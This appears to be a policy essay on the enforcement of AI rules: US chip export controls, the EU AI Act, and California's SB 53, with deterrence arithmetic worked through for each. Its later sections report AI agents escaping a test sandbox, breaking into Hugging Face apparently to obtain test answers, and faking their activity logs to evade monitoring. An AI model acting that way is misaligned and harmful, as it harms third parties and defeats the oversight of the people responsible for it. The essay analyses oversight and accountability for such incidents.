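Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The companies had to describe their training plans, say who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and provide safety test results. The first reports were due in late January 2024. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, under which wilfully withholding information can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

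In September 2024 BIS proposed a permanent, quarterly version of the duty, which it expected to cover at most 15 companies. It never finalized that rule, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. By most outside estimates, the first model above the threshold was xAI's Grok 3, released the following month.

Complying had required only some staff time and the loss of some secrecy, so developers who had stalled gained little over those who had reported. The government lost more, because it gave up the reports just as developers were crossing the threshold. The revocation was easy to foresee, since the Republican platform of 2024 had promised it. Presidents can issue executive orders, and revoke those of their predecessors, without a vote in Congress.

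### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in its last week in office and gave exporters until 15 May 2025 to comply. The rule sorted the world into three groups, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025). Exporters could ship advanced chips fairly freely to 19 low-risk destinations, hardly at all to 25 embargoed ones, and up to a limit to every other country, including Israel, Iceland and much of Eastern Europe. The rule also restricted some rentals of chips to Chinese AI developers by presuming that the rental would lead to an illegal export of the trained model, according to Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* (2025).

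On the day the rule came out, Nvidia called it "unprecedented and misguided" (Semafor, *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence*, 2025), though some AI companies supported it. On 13 May, two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It objected to the burden on industry and the tension with countries in the second tier (Swanson, *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule, Issues Targeted Guidance*, 2025). BIS promised a replacement but gave no date.

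Any company that had spent those four months preparing licence applications got nothing for the money. Nvidia, which had fought the rule, and other American chipmakers soon agreed to sell hundreds of thousands of chips to the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. Wall Street Pit's *Nvidia CEO Blasts U.S. Export Controls as a Failure* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, praised the withdrawal.

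Data-centre operators in Southeast Asia also gained at first, because Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips appeared free to rent them. Operators built capacity for that demand, according to National Law Review. The November 2026 rule then put the business at risk. Its limit of 12,000,000 units of processing performance is less than half of the 26,900,000 that the Diffusion Rule would have let each customer import every year without a licence, although the old limit counted chips shipped and the new one counts capacity made available to Chinese and other restricted companies. According to WilmerHale, BIS also now reads the 2023 control as covering some rentals and advises companies that broke it to report themselves.

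The Emirates got better terms than Southeast Asia. Exporters still need a licence to send most advanced chips there, but BIS presumes approval, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil have no such presumption. BIS says these five countries pose a higher risk of diversion, so the Emirates' better terms may reflect different conduct as well as better bargaining.

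### Licences for the H20 and H200

Nvidia had already paid to design the H20 to comply with the October 2023 limits when the government restricted the chip in April 2025. The company first estimated its loss on unsold stock and purchase commitments at $5.5 billion, then lowered the figure to $4.5 billion. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied Trump in person to loosen the restrictions on sales to China. In July 2025 the government said it would grant licences.

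In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from licensed chips sold to China. Lawyers doubted that this was legal, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export-control statute forbids fees for licence applications. Nvidia told investors later that month that the government had not published a rule for collecting the money. There was also little revenue to share, because Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip. Nvidia said in November that large orders had never arrived.

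In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales to China of the H200, a considerably stronger chip, in return for 25% of the revenue. In January 2026 the government arranged to collect this share as an import tariff on chips that pass through the United States on their way to China. *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, about 2% of its revenue, and then stopped without giving a reason. The government's 25% share of those sales would be $600 million.

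Nvidia's lobbying reopened a market the government had closed, whereas its engineering had given it no lasting protection. The arrangement also gave the government a financial interest in sales it had restricted for national security reasons. Trump defended sales of less advanced chips in November 2026, saying that "selling the other chips is a good thing" (CBS News, *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*). Legal sales of older chips might also take customers away from smugglers.

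### The affiliates rule and the truce with China

Until September 2025, a company on the Entity List could often keep buying American goods through an unlisted subsidiary. The affiliates rule, which took effect on 29 September, extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties own at least 50%. *BIS's 50% Rule* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that stakes are added together, so the rule applies to a company if two listed companies own 30% and 20% of it. The rule covers all controlled exports, but it added few restrictions on advanced AI chips, which already needed a licence if the buyer had a Chinese parent. It added more on the equipment and materials that listed Chinese chipmakers buy.

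The United States suspended the affiliates rule after six weeks, under a truce that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on in South Korea on 30 October. Under the same truce, China suspended export restrictions on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) set the US suspension to end on 9 November 2026, "absent a future extension".

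In late September 2026 the two governments prolonged the truce to 10 January 2027, but BIS published nothing for weeks. On 28 October, Dechert's *BIS Affiliates Rule* (2026) still warned exporters that the rule would return on 10 November. BIS extended the suspension by two months on 9 November, the last possible day. It did not change the rule's text and put off considering the public's comments, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). BIS gave no substantive reason for the extension, though the new date matches the truce, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) points out.

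Exporters that bought ownership data and rebuilt their screening in autumn 2025 have so far used them for this purpose for six weeks, and those that waited have saved the expense. The unlisted subsidiaries gained most, because their suppliers could keep selling to them. The number of transactions may be modest. PolicyRisk's *One-Year Halt on Tighter Export Rules for Watchlisted Firms* reports that BIS expected 245 fewer licence applications during the year's suspension. That is under 1% of the applications BIS handles in a year, though the figure excludes sales that exporters would have abandoned without applying.

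Law firms disagree about what the suspension covers. Crowell & Moring tells clients they must still investigate when they know a listed company owns part of a customer but not how much. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) says BIS suspended all the changes the rule had made, which would include that duty.

### Why it can pay to wait or bargain

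Suppose a company can prepare for a rule in advance at a cost of 1, or wait and prepare in a hurry at a cost of 3 if the rule takes effect. Waiting is cheaper on average whenever the chance of the rule taking effect is below one third. At those costs, an exporter that put the chance of the affiliates rule returning in November 2026 at one in four was right to wait, because waiting had an expected cost of 0.75.

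The same uncertainty weakens deterrence once a rule is in force. If the government will punish a violation only while it still supports the rule, the earlier condition becomes

s × p × r × (g + b) ≥ g,

where s is now the chance that the rule survives until the case is decided. With the usual payoffs (g = 1, b = 9), p × r must reach 10% for a rule that is sure to last and 20% for one with an even chance. Repeal does not legally excuse earlier violations, but a government that has given up on a rule has little reason to spend prosecutors' time on it.

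A company can also try to lower s. If it faces a $4.5 billion loss, as Nvidia did over the H20, reducing the chance of that loss by one percentage point is worth $45 million. Lobbying can therefore be a good investment even when it will probably fail.

When companies expect a rule to last, some also come to defend it, because those that have paid to comply want their competitors to pay too. If companies expect a reversal, few prepare, and few object when the government drops the rule.

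A foreign state has other means of pressure. China announced broad controls on rare earths on 9 October 2025, ten days after the affiliates rule took effect, and within the month Washington agreed to suspend the rule. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, a metal used in semiconductors, and its export controls helped make Washington back down in the trade war, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). A government that sees this will put more effort into finding something the United States needs and less into complying with American rules.

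### Bargaining chips and open repeal

The affiliates rule may have been more useful as a bargaining chip than as a rule. The United States suspended it in return for access to minerals that its manufacturers could not quickly replace. It also kept the rule in reserve, since the restrictions return automatically unless BIS acts. This resembles the snapback procedure for Iran but is weaker, because BIS can extend its own suspension by publishing a notice, whereas keeping the Iran sanctions lifted required winning a vote in the Security Council.

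An enforcer loses little credibility by holding back a punishment if it gets compliance in return. Syria at least promised to surrender the weapons that had provoked the American threat. In the truce with China, the United States got rare earths, but listed companies remained free to buy through their subsidiaries. The deal may still have been good, but those companies learned from it that they can get relief without changing their conduct.

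The withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule can be defended because BIS excused nobody. The compliance date had not arrived, so no company had violated the rule. A government that thinks its predecessor's rule is bad should be able to repeal it, and observers then learn about its policy but little about how it treats violators. The same is true of the revocation of Executive Order 14110. Keeping a bad rule merely to look consistent would prolong its harm, and the next government might repeal it anyway.

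BIS announced the repeal of the Diffusion Rule in May 2025 but did not complete it until November 2026. In the meantime, exporters had to work out which parts of the published regulations still applied. ArentFox Schiff (2025) feared that the affiliates rule would also remain in the regulations and confuse exporters. An open repeal on the first day would have avoided much of the later dispute over Chinese subsidiaries.

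### Whether companies and governments discount the next rule

The opposing argument is that each reversal lowers everyone's estimate of s for later rules. Some companies do seem to have acted on a lower estimate. Dechert's warning of October 2026 addressed companies that had "paused or deprioritized" their work on the affiliates rule, and Mondaq's *Ignorance Is Not Bliss* (2026) told exporters to prepare for the rule while watching for another postponement. These warnings are weak evidence of how many companies waited, partly because law firms sell compliance work and so have reason to stress the danger of waiting.

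Nvidia's forecast for the quarter after October 2026 includes no data-centre computing revenue from China, even though the government had approved some sales. The company may doubt that American permission will last, or it may equally expect Chinese buyers to stay away, as they did with the H20. If it does doubt the permission, reversals have made American promises to allow trade less credible, as well as threats to stop it. Operators in Southeast Asia have a similar reason for doubt, since they invested while BIS appeared to permit rentals.

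China has bargained over the controls while preparing to do without American chips. On 24 November 2026 it extended the suspension of its own ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but only until 27 January 2027. Both governments are therefore using suspended rules as leverage against each other, for a few months at a time. China's policy of replacing American chips predates all of these reversals, so they did not cause it.

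Beijing also objected that the November rule on data centres violated understandings between the two leaders, and threatened countermeasures. Once a government has traded one restriction away, the other side may treat the next one as a breach of the deal. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Trump has suggested his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on chips for Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Still, BIS released the data-centre rule three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, which suggests that Washington does not give up every restriction to preserve the truce.

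On 30 September 2025, a day after the affiliates rule took effect, the Dutch government issued an order giving it powers over Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips with a Chinese owner on the Entity List. A Dutch court ruling records that American officials had said in June that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive would probably have to go if the company wanted an exemption. The Dutch government cited mismanagement and denied acting under American pressure. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and carmakers ran short of parts. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November, nine days after the United States had suspended the affiliates rule. Whatever its motive, the Dutch government had suffered serious disruption over a step that would have helped Nexperia satisfy a rule the United States then suspended. An ally in a similar position might reasonably wait before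 acting.

Malaysia, by contrast, is tightening its rules. According to The Vanguard USA, its trade minister said in November 2026, shortly before the American data-centre rule came out, that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Malaysia may have its own reasons for wanting this information, but its government does not seem to expect American controls to disappear.

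The data-centre rule will be a better test. It took effect on 19 November, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, so operators that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain licences. The truce expires more than five weeks before that deadline, on 10 January. An operator that expects the two governments to bargain over the rule can therefore apply for a licence and keep its Chinese customers while it waits to see what happens in January.

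## The European Union's AI Act and its first enforcement steps

The European Union has kept its main rule for frontier developers since 2024, whereas the United States withdrew or suspended several of its compute rules soon after issuing them. But for the first year in which companies had to obey the EU rule, nobody could penalise them for breaking it. The European Commission, the Union's executive body, gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. By early December it had sent two rounds of questions to AI companies and announced no fines.

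### What the Act requires

The AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose models. The Commission defines these as models that can generate language and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Anyone who offers such a model in the EU, wherever they are based, must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

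The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, for example through cyberattacks, biological weapons or a loss of human control. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, which can be well before the model is finished. The provider must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack.

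A provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold can argue that the model is safe, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The burden of argument therefore falls on the provider above the threshold and on the Commission below it. The threshold is sharp, as Schelling advised, but the Act permits the Commission to respond to violations and almost never requires it to.

The Commission's AI Office has "sole authority" to enforce the rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), so no other authority can act if the Commission does not. Because the Commission also negotiates trade with the United States and promotes European AI, it falls short of Schelling's ideal agent, who suffers no side effects from carrying out a threat.

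### A year without penalties

Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission's powers to enforce them. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to use warnings from a panel of independent scientists during the year before enforcement. But it appointed the panel's members only in June 2026, so there was no panel to send warnings for ten of those twelve months.

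In practice the AI Office relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff discussed risk assessments with developers. It also had a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Providers can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

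Meta and xAI faced few consequences at first for refusing. They had the same legal duties as other providers and could show compliance in other ways, although the Commission warned that companies outside the code might receive more requests for information. The Commission offered signatories some leniency, saying that during the first year it would treat those that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

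The Commission could probably not fine a company for a violation that began and ended in the year before its enforcement powers took effect. A violation that was still going on when those powers took effect was riskier. The clearest example is a missing summary of training data, since anyone can check whether a company has published one. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, many companies had neither published theirs by August 2026 nor joined the informal dialogues. Some may have had only older models, or doubted that the Act covered them. Since a missing summary is so easy to detect, the problem was not a lack of surveillance.

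The leading developers did more. The European Commission says that most providers of the most advanced models signed the code and are implementing it. These developers would have to deal with the AI Office more than others would, and they had more European sales to lose.

### From a question to a fine

The Commission has five main powers, each harder to use than the last.

| Step | What the Commission can do | What it costs to use |
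| --- | --- | --- |
| Request for information | Ask for documents and answers by a deadline | Staff time to check the replies |
| Evaluation | Test the model, or appoint experts to do so | Scarce specialists and secure facilities |
| Corrective measures | Require the provider to comply or reduce a risk | Evidence that will stand up in court |
| Market restriction | Limit, withdraw or recall the model in the EU | European customers lose a product, and its home government may retaliate |
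| Fine | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Proof of intent or negligence, a hearing and probably a long appeal |

The Commission can skip steps in the enforcement process. For example, it does not have to prove that a model is dangerous before fining a company for refusing to answer a request or to give access for an evaluation. It can also accept a provider's promise to reduce a risk, make the promise binding and close the case.

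A shortage of staff limits even the early enforcement steps. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety a few months before enforcement began, as Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In September 2026 the Commission was still building secure facilities where it could test advanced models itself (etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026)). Until these are ready, it will depend heavily on what developers and their chosen evaluators tell it.

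The AI Office has opened channels for whistleblowers and for businesses that build on other companies' models. These channels may raise p, but they do not directly raise r.

### The largest fine and the gain from a violation

Three per cent of annual turnover is about eleven days of sales. The €15 million alternative applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million.

A hypothetical developer with a yearly turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of €600 million. A new model would add €50 million a week to its profits, and the developer could release it sooner by skipping safety tests. If the developer would keep the profits after paying the fine, p × r must be at least the gain from releasing early divided by the maximum fine to deter it.

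| Time saved by skipping tests | Gain | Share of violations to punish with the maximum fine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 weeks | €100 million | 17% |
| 6 weeks | €300 million | 50% |
| 12 weeks | €600 million | 100% |
| More than 12 weeks | More than €600 million | No share suffices |

So the fine can deter a developer from cutting a short test but not a long one. In a close race, cutting a test might also win customers who would otherwise have gone permanently to a rival.

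Delay helped violators in the export-control cases, but it may not do so under the AI Act. The Act bases the maximum fine on turnover in the preceding financial year. If that means the year before the decision, as in EU competition law, a two-year delay would quadruple the maximum fine for a developer whose sales double every year.

Losing the European market would hurt much more. If the same developer made a fifth of its sales in the EU, withdrawing all its models there for a year would cost it €4 billion in revenue, nearly seven times the maximum fine. European businesses that build their products on those models would also suffer. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, wants Europe to develop its own models so that it does not depend on American and Chinese ones, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Until Europe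 does so, a threat to remove the leading models is hard to believe, except perhaps after a disaster.

### The requests of August 2026

The Commission first used its new powers three weeks after getting them, when it sent AI companies requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The Commission's own accounts give no date, but the earlier one fits the other evidence. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had received requests. Mondaq's date probably comes from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published on the weekend of 29 August.

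The Commission did not publish a list of recipients. Virkkunen later told reporters that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety and about twenty others received questions on copyright and training data. Mondaq puts more than 30 companies in the copyright group alone, apparently confusing that group with the total. Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients. The safety questions covered security, testing by outside experts, and how companies monitor a model after release. The Commission enclosed guidance on how outside experts should test models.

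Each letter was titled "Simple request for information". Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model for failing to comply with a request, as well as for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, also reads the Act as making refusal punishable in itself. The rules are looser for some AI products that the AI Office supervises, where a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if it answers and misleads the Commission. No company tested the penalty for refusal. Virkkunen said in an interview, reported in Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, that every company asked about safety had replied by 9 November and that the AI Office was analysing the answers.

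By then the Commission had gone further with OpenAI and Anthropic. Over the summer, AI agents the two companies were testing had broken into other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. On 6 November it sent them specific questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the questions covered every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since. The scientific panel, now at work, contributed some of the questions.

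Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked a full picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies sometimes seemed not to know what their agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). Companies cannot report incidents they have missed. A company that knew of an incident and did not report it may have broken the law. However, the Act's definition of a serious incident centres on harms such as death, damage to critical infrastructure and serious damage to property, so it might not cover a break-in at a software company.

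On 23 November, the AI Office briefed the panel on its "first enforcement actions". By early December, the Commission had announced no formal evaluation, corrective measure or market restriction under the rules for general-purpose models.

### Models that escape from tests

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin say this exemption covers the summer's incidents. A Commission official answered that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico expects this broad reading to lead to the first court battles over the Act.

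For an unreleased model, the Act's wording seems to support the lawyers' reading. Most of the Act's duties fall on companies that put a model on the European market, and breaking into a computer does not put a model on the market. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which hardly describes an accidental escape.

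The Commission's best argument is that the Act already applies before a model's release. Providers must notify the Commission while a model with systemic risk is still in development, according to its *General FAQ*, so the exemption cannot cover everything that happens before release. The argument is even stronger for a model that was already on the market when the company tested it again, because the exemption covers only testing before a model goes on the market.

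Even if the courts accept the official's reading, a developer with careless containment breaks no rule until a model gets out and affects Europe. If one careless test in a hundred leads to that, the Commission can respond to at most 1% of careless tests, far below the 10% needed for deterrence in the earlier examples. Developers have other reasons to avoid an escape, such as lawsuits and embarrassment, but the Act would add little to them.

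The Commission can work around part of the problem by asking how a company secures the models it has already released, since the same staff and procedures probably protect its unreleased models too. It can ask this without settling what the exemption means. Fining a company for an escape would bring that question to court, where the Commission might lose a power that it can now at least threaten to use.

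### Patience or reluctance

On the favourable reading, the Commission has not fined anyone because it is enforcing the Act in stages. It said in advance that it would start with dialogue and use its formal powers if that was not enough. It did roughly that with OpenAI and Anthropic, moving from voluntary documents to formal questions within a few months. Virkkunen told reporters that requests for information always come first and that investigations can follow.

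The other reading is that the Commission is reluctant to punish large American companies and keeps asking questions to delay the decision. A file of questions and answers looks much the same under either reading. American paper mills, at least, did not respond to formal notices that carried no fine.

Four months without a fine is almost no evidence of whether the Commission will enforce the AI Act, because even a determined regulator would be unlikely to finish a case in that time. The Commission took nearly two years to fine X, Elon Musk's social network, under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms.

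That law offers a longer record. The Commission has supervised the largest platforms since 2023, opened more than a dozen proceedings and reached 20 preliminary findings of a violation, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. It has fined three companies:

- AliExpress, €550 million
- Temu, €200 million
- X, €120 million

Critics call this hesitant. The Commission replies that its decisions must withstand court challenges and that it wants to improve services, not impose fines for their own sake. It recently closed one case against Meta after the company promised, among other things, to make it easier to report illegal content. As with Syria's promise to disarm, the value of such a settlement depends on whether the company does what it promised.

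The two Chinese retailers received 86% of the €870 million in fines, but the companies broke different rules, and three cases are too few to show whether the Commission goes easy on American firms. The Commission also fined Google €890 million in July 2026 under the Digital Markets Act, its competition law for large platforms. By September, etailment reports, Google was changing its search results to stop favouring its own services. The fine was well under 1% of the yearly sales of Google's parent company, and the law allows up to 10%.

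American pressure has made such decisions riskier. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on American chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. A week later the Commission held back a competition fine on Google after its own trade commissioner objected, but it imposed the €2.95 billion fine within days. After the Commission fined X that December, the United States barred entry to Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act. The pressure has delayed fines and may have kept some low, but it has not stopped them. The threat over chips is especially relevant to the AI Act because European developers and data centres depend on American chips.

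This record suggests that the Commission does punish large companies, but slowly and with penalties well below the legal maximum. This approach works better for regulating a platform that will offer much the same service in two years than a frontier developer, which may have replaced the model in question several times before a decision arrives.

The Commission could act sooner by using the answers to the November questions. It can fine a company solely for giving an incomplete or misleading answer. It would have to prove what the company knew and left out, which is much easier than proving that a model was dangerous, and it might avoid most of the dispute over models under test.

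## California's SB 53 and companies' own safety pledges

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires each large frontier developer to write its own safety rules and makes it liable for breaking them, whereas the EU's AI Act sets developers' duties itself. A watchdog group alleged the first breach within six weeks, but the state has not announced a penalty. After OpenAI's agents attacked another company that summer, California sued OpenAI mainly under much older laws.

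Developers have also made promises that nobody else can enforce. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew the best known of these, a promise to pause development. Six months later, Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work anyway.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Each must publish a safety framework and comply with it, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

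The company must explain in its framework how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, including risk from models it uses only internally. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It does not specify which capabilities are too dangerous or which safeguards a company must adopt.

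Large developers must also publish a report with each new model and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. They may not make materially false statements about their compliance, but a statement made reasonably and in good faith is exempt.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million before passing the bill, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. Press reports put OpenAI's annualized revenue at more than $40 billion in August 2026 and Anthropic's at more than $65 billion at the end of July.

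| Yearly revenue | Time needed to earn $1 million |
| --- | --- |
| $500 million (SB 53's threshold) | 17.5 hours |
| $40 billion (OpenAI) | 13 minutes |
| $65 billion (Anthropic) | 8 minutes |

For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the AI Act's maximum penalty of 3% of turnover is 600 times SB 53's maximum for one violation. The total penalty under SB 53 therefore depends heavily on how a court counts violations, and the penalty section does not specify whether releasing a model without a required safeguard is one violation or a new one each day. If early release earns a developer $50 million a week, a court would have to find 50 violations to cancel one week's gain, even if detection and punishment were certain.

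A lawsuit also exposes a company's internal documents and brings bad publicity, which may well worry a frontier developer more than the money does.

### When the company writes the rule

A developer that cannot meet a requirement in its own framework can avoid a violation either by interpreting the framework so that the requirement does not apply or by amending the framework.

SB 53 lets a company amend its safety pledges, but the company must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of making a material change. If a developer learns a week before a launch that a safeguard it pledged won't be ready, it could drop the requirement, launch on time and publish its reasons three weeks later. The law does not make clear whether the old text still binds the company until it publishes the change.

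Reinterpreting a framework is even easier than changing it, because the company can say it is only clarifying what the framework already meant. Suppose the attorney general would punish half of all clear violations, but companies can explain away three out of four alleged violations as a matter of wording. The response probability r then falls from 50% to 12.5%. Vague frameworks make such explanations easier, so SB 53 gives companies a reason to avoid precise commitments.

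There is still a decent case for the law. Legislators know less than developers about which safeguards work, and a fixed list of required safeguards would soon be out of date. A company that weakens its framework must publish the change and its reasons, which may embarrass it with customers and employees. The law could therefore discourage a company from abandoning its promises even if it is never fined, but only if outsiders can tell when a promise has changed.

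### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. According to Fortune (2026), the framework bars OpenAI from releasing a High-risk model until it has put safeguards in place.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of leaving out some of those safeguards. The dispute concerned protections against misalignment, in which a model works against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging safety research (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The Midas Project said the High rating made these protections compulsory.

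OpenAI replied that its framework required the safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. It said it had broken no rule because GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model.

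OpenAI's reading is somewhat reasonable. A model that cannot pursue a plan for long has fewer chances to sabotage anything, and the company's internal safety advisers agreed that this one fell short. OpenAI also wrote in the safety report that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High level and was treating it as such as a precaution. If regulators punish a company for the consequences of a cautious rating, it may rate its next model less cautiously.

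The timing counts against OpenAI, which could have clarified the framework months earlier but did so only when the stricter reading would have hindered a release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, said the text did not look ambiguous to him. OpenAI's reading also depends on measuring long-range autonomy, which the company admits it cannot do reliably. It has no definitive test and relies on substitutes. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

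SB 53's good-faith exemption might protect OpenAI's statement that it had complied, but it covers only statements. If a court preferred the stricter reading of OpenAI's safety framework, the missing safeguards would still be a violation. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and legislators could tell them to do the same with safety frameworks. Otherwise, a judge might read the framework in OpenAI's favor, as judges tend to do for defendants when an unclear rule carries a penalty.

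The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. A week later Attorney General Rob Bonta said he was building an AI accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). No public action over GPT-5.3-Codex is known to have followed. Bonta may be investigating, or he may have accepted OpenAI's reading or decided the case was not worth the effort. Other developers can see only that OpenAI called its own rule ambiguous and has faced no public penalty.

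### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. The agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but they exploited a software flaw to get out and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board that others had set up inside OpenAI's systems, and that some 700 joined the attack. They were apparently trying to get the answers to their test.

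The attack lasted about two and a half days. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI has said that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The victim therefore detected the violation, and regulators can hardly count on that happening in other cases.

SB 53 did not require a report of the attack. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold". Under the law, a loss of control or the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk. The Assembly's analysis shows that legislators deliberately narrowed some of these categories to incidents that cause actual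 harm.

A closer match is the category covering a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Mission Local reports that the agents faked parts of their activity logs. The law excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it, but OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking, not deception of its monitors. Snow's conclusion is still defensible, because a break-in at a software company falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. In a closer case, the developer would make that judgement itself before the state learned of the incident.

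The Hugging Face attack could still have violated another part of SB 53. Frameworks must cover the risk that a model used internally gets around the company's controls, and a company must follow its framework whether or not an incident is reportable. Fortune (2026) reported in July that experts again doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment, the same safeguards at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

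### What the states did

The first states to respond collectively had no equivalent of SB 53 to enforce. On 3 August, fifteen attorneys general, led by Iowa's, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company may have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They told OpenAI to preserve its records and protect whistleblowers, asked it to stop testing advanced hacking until it could do so safely, and promised "decisive action".

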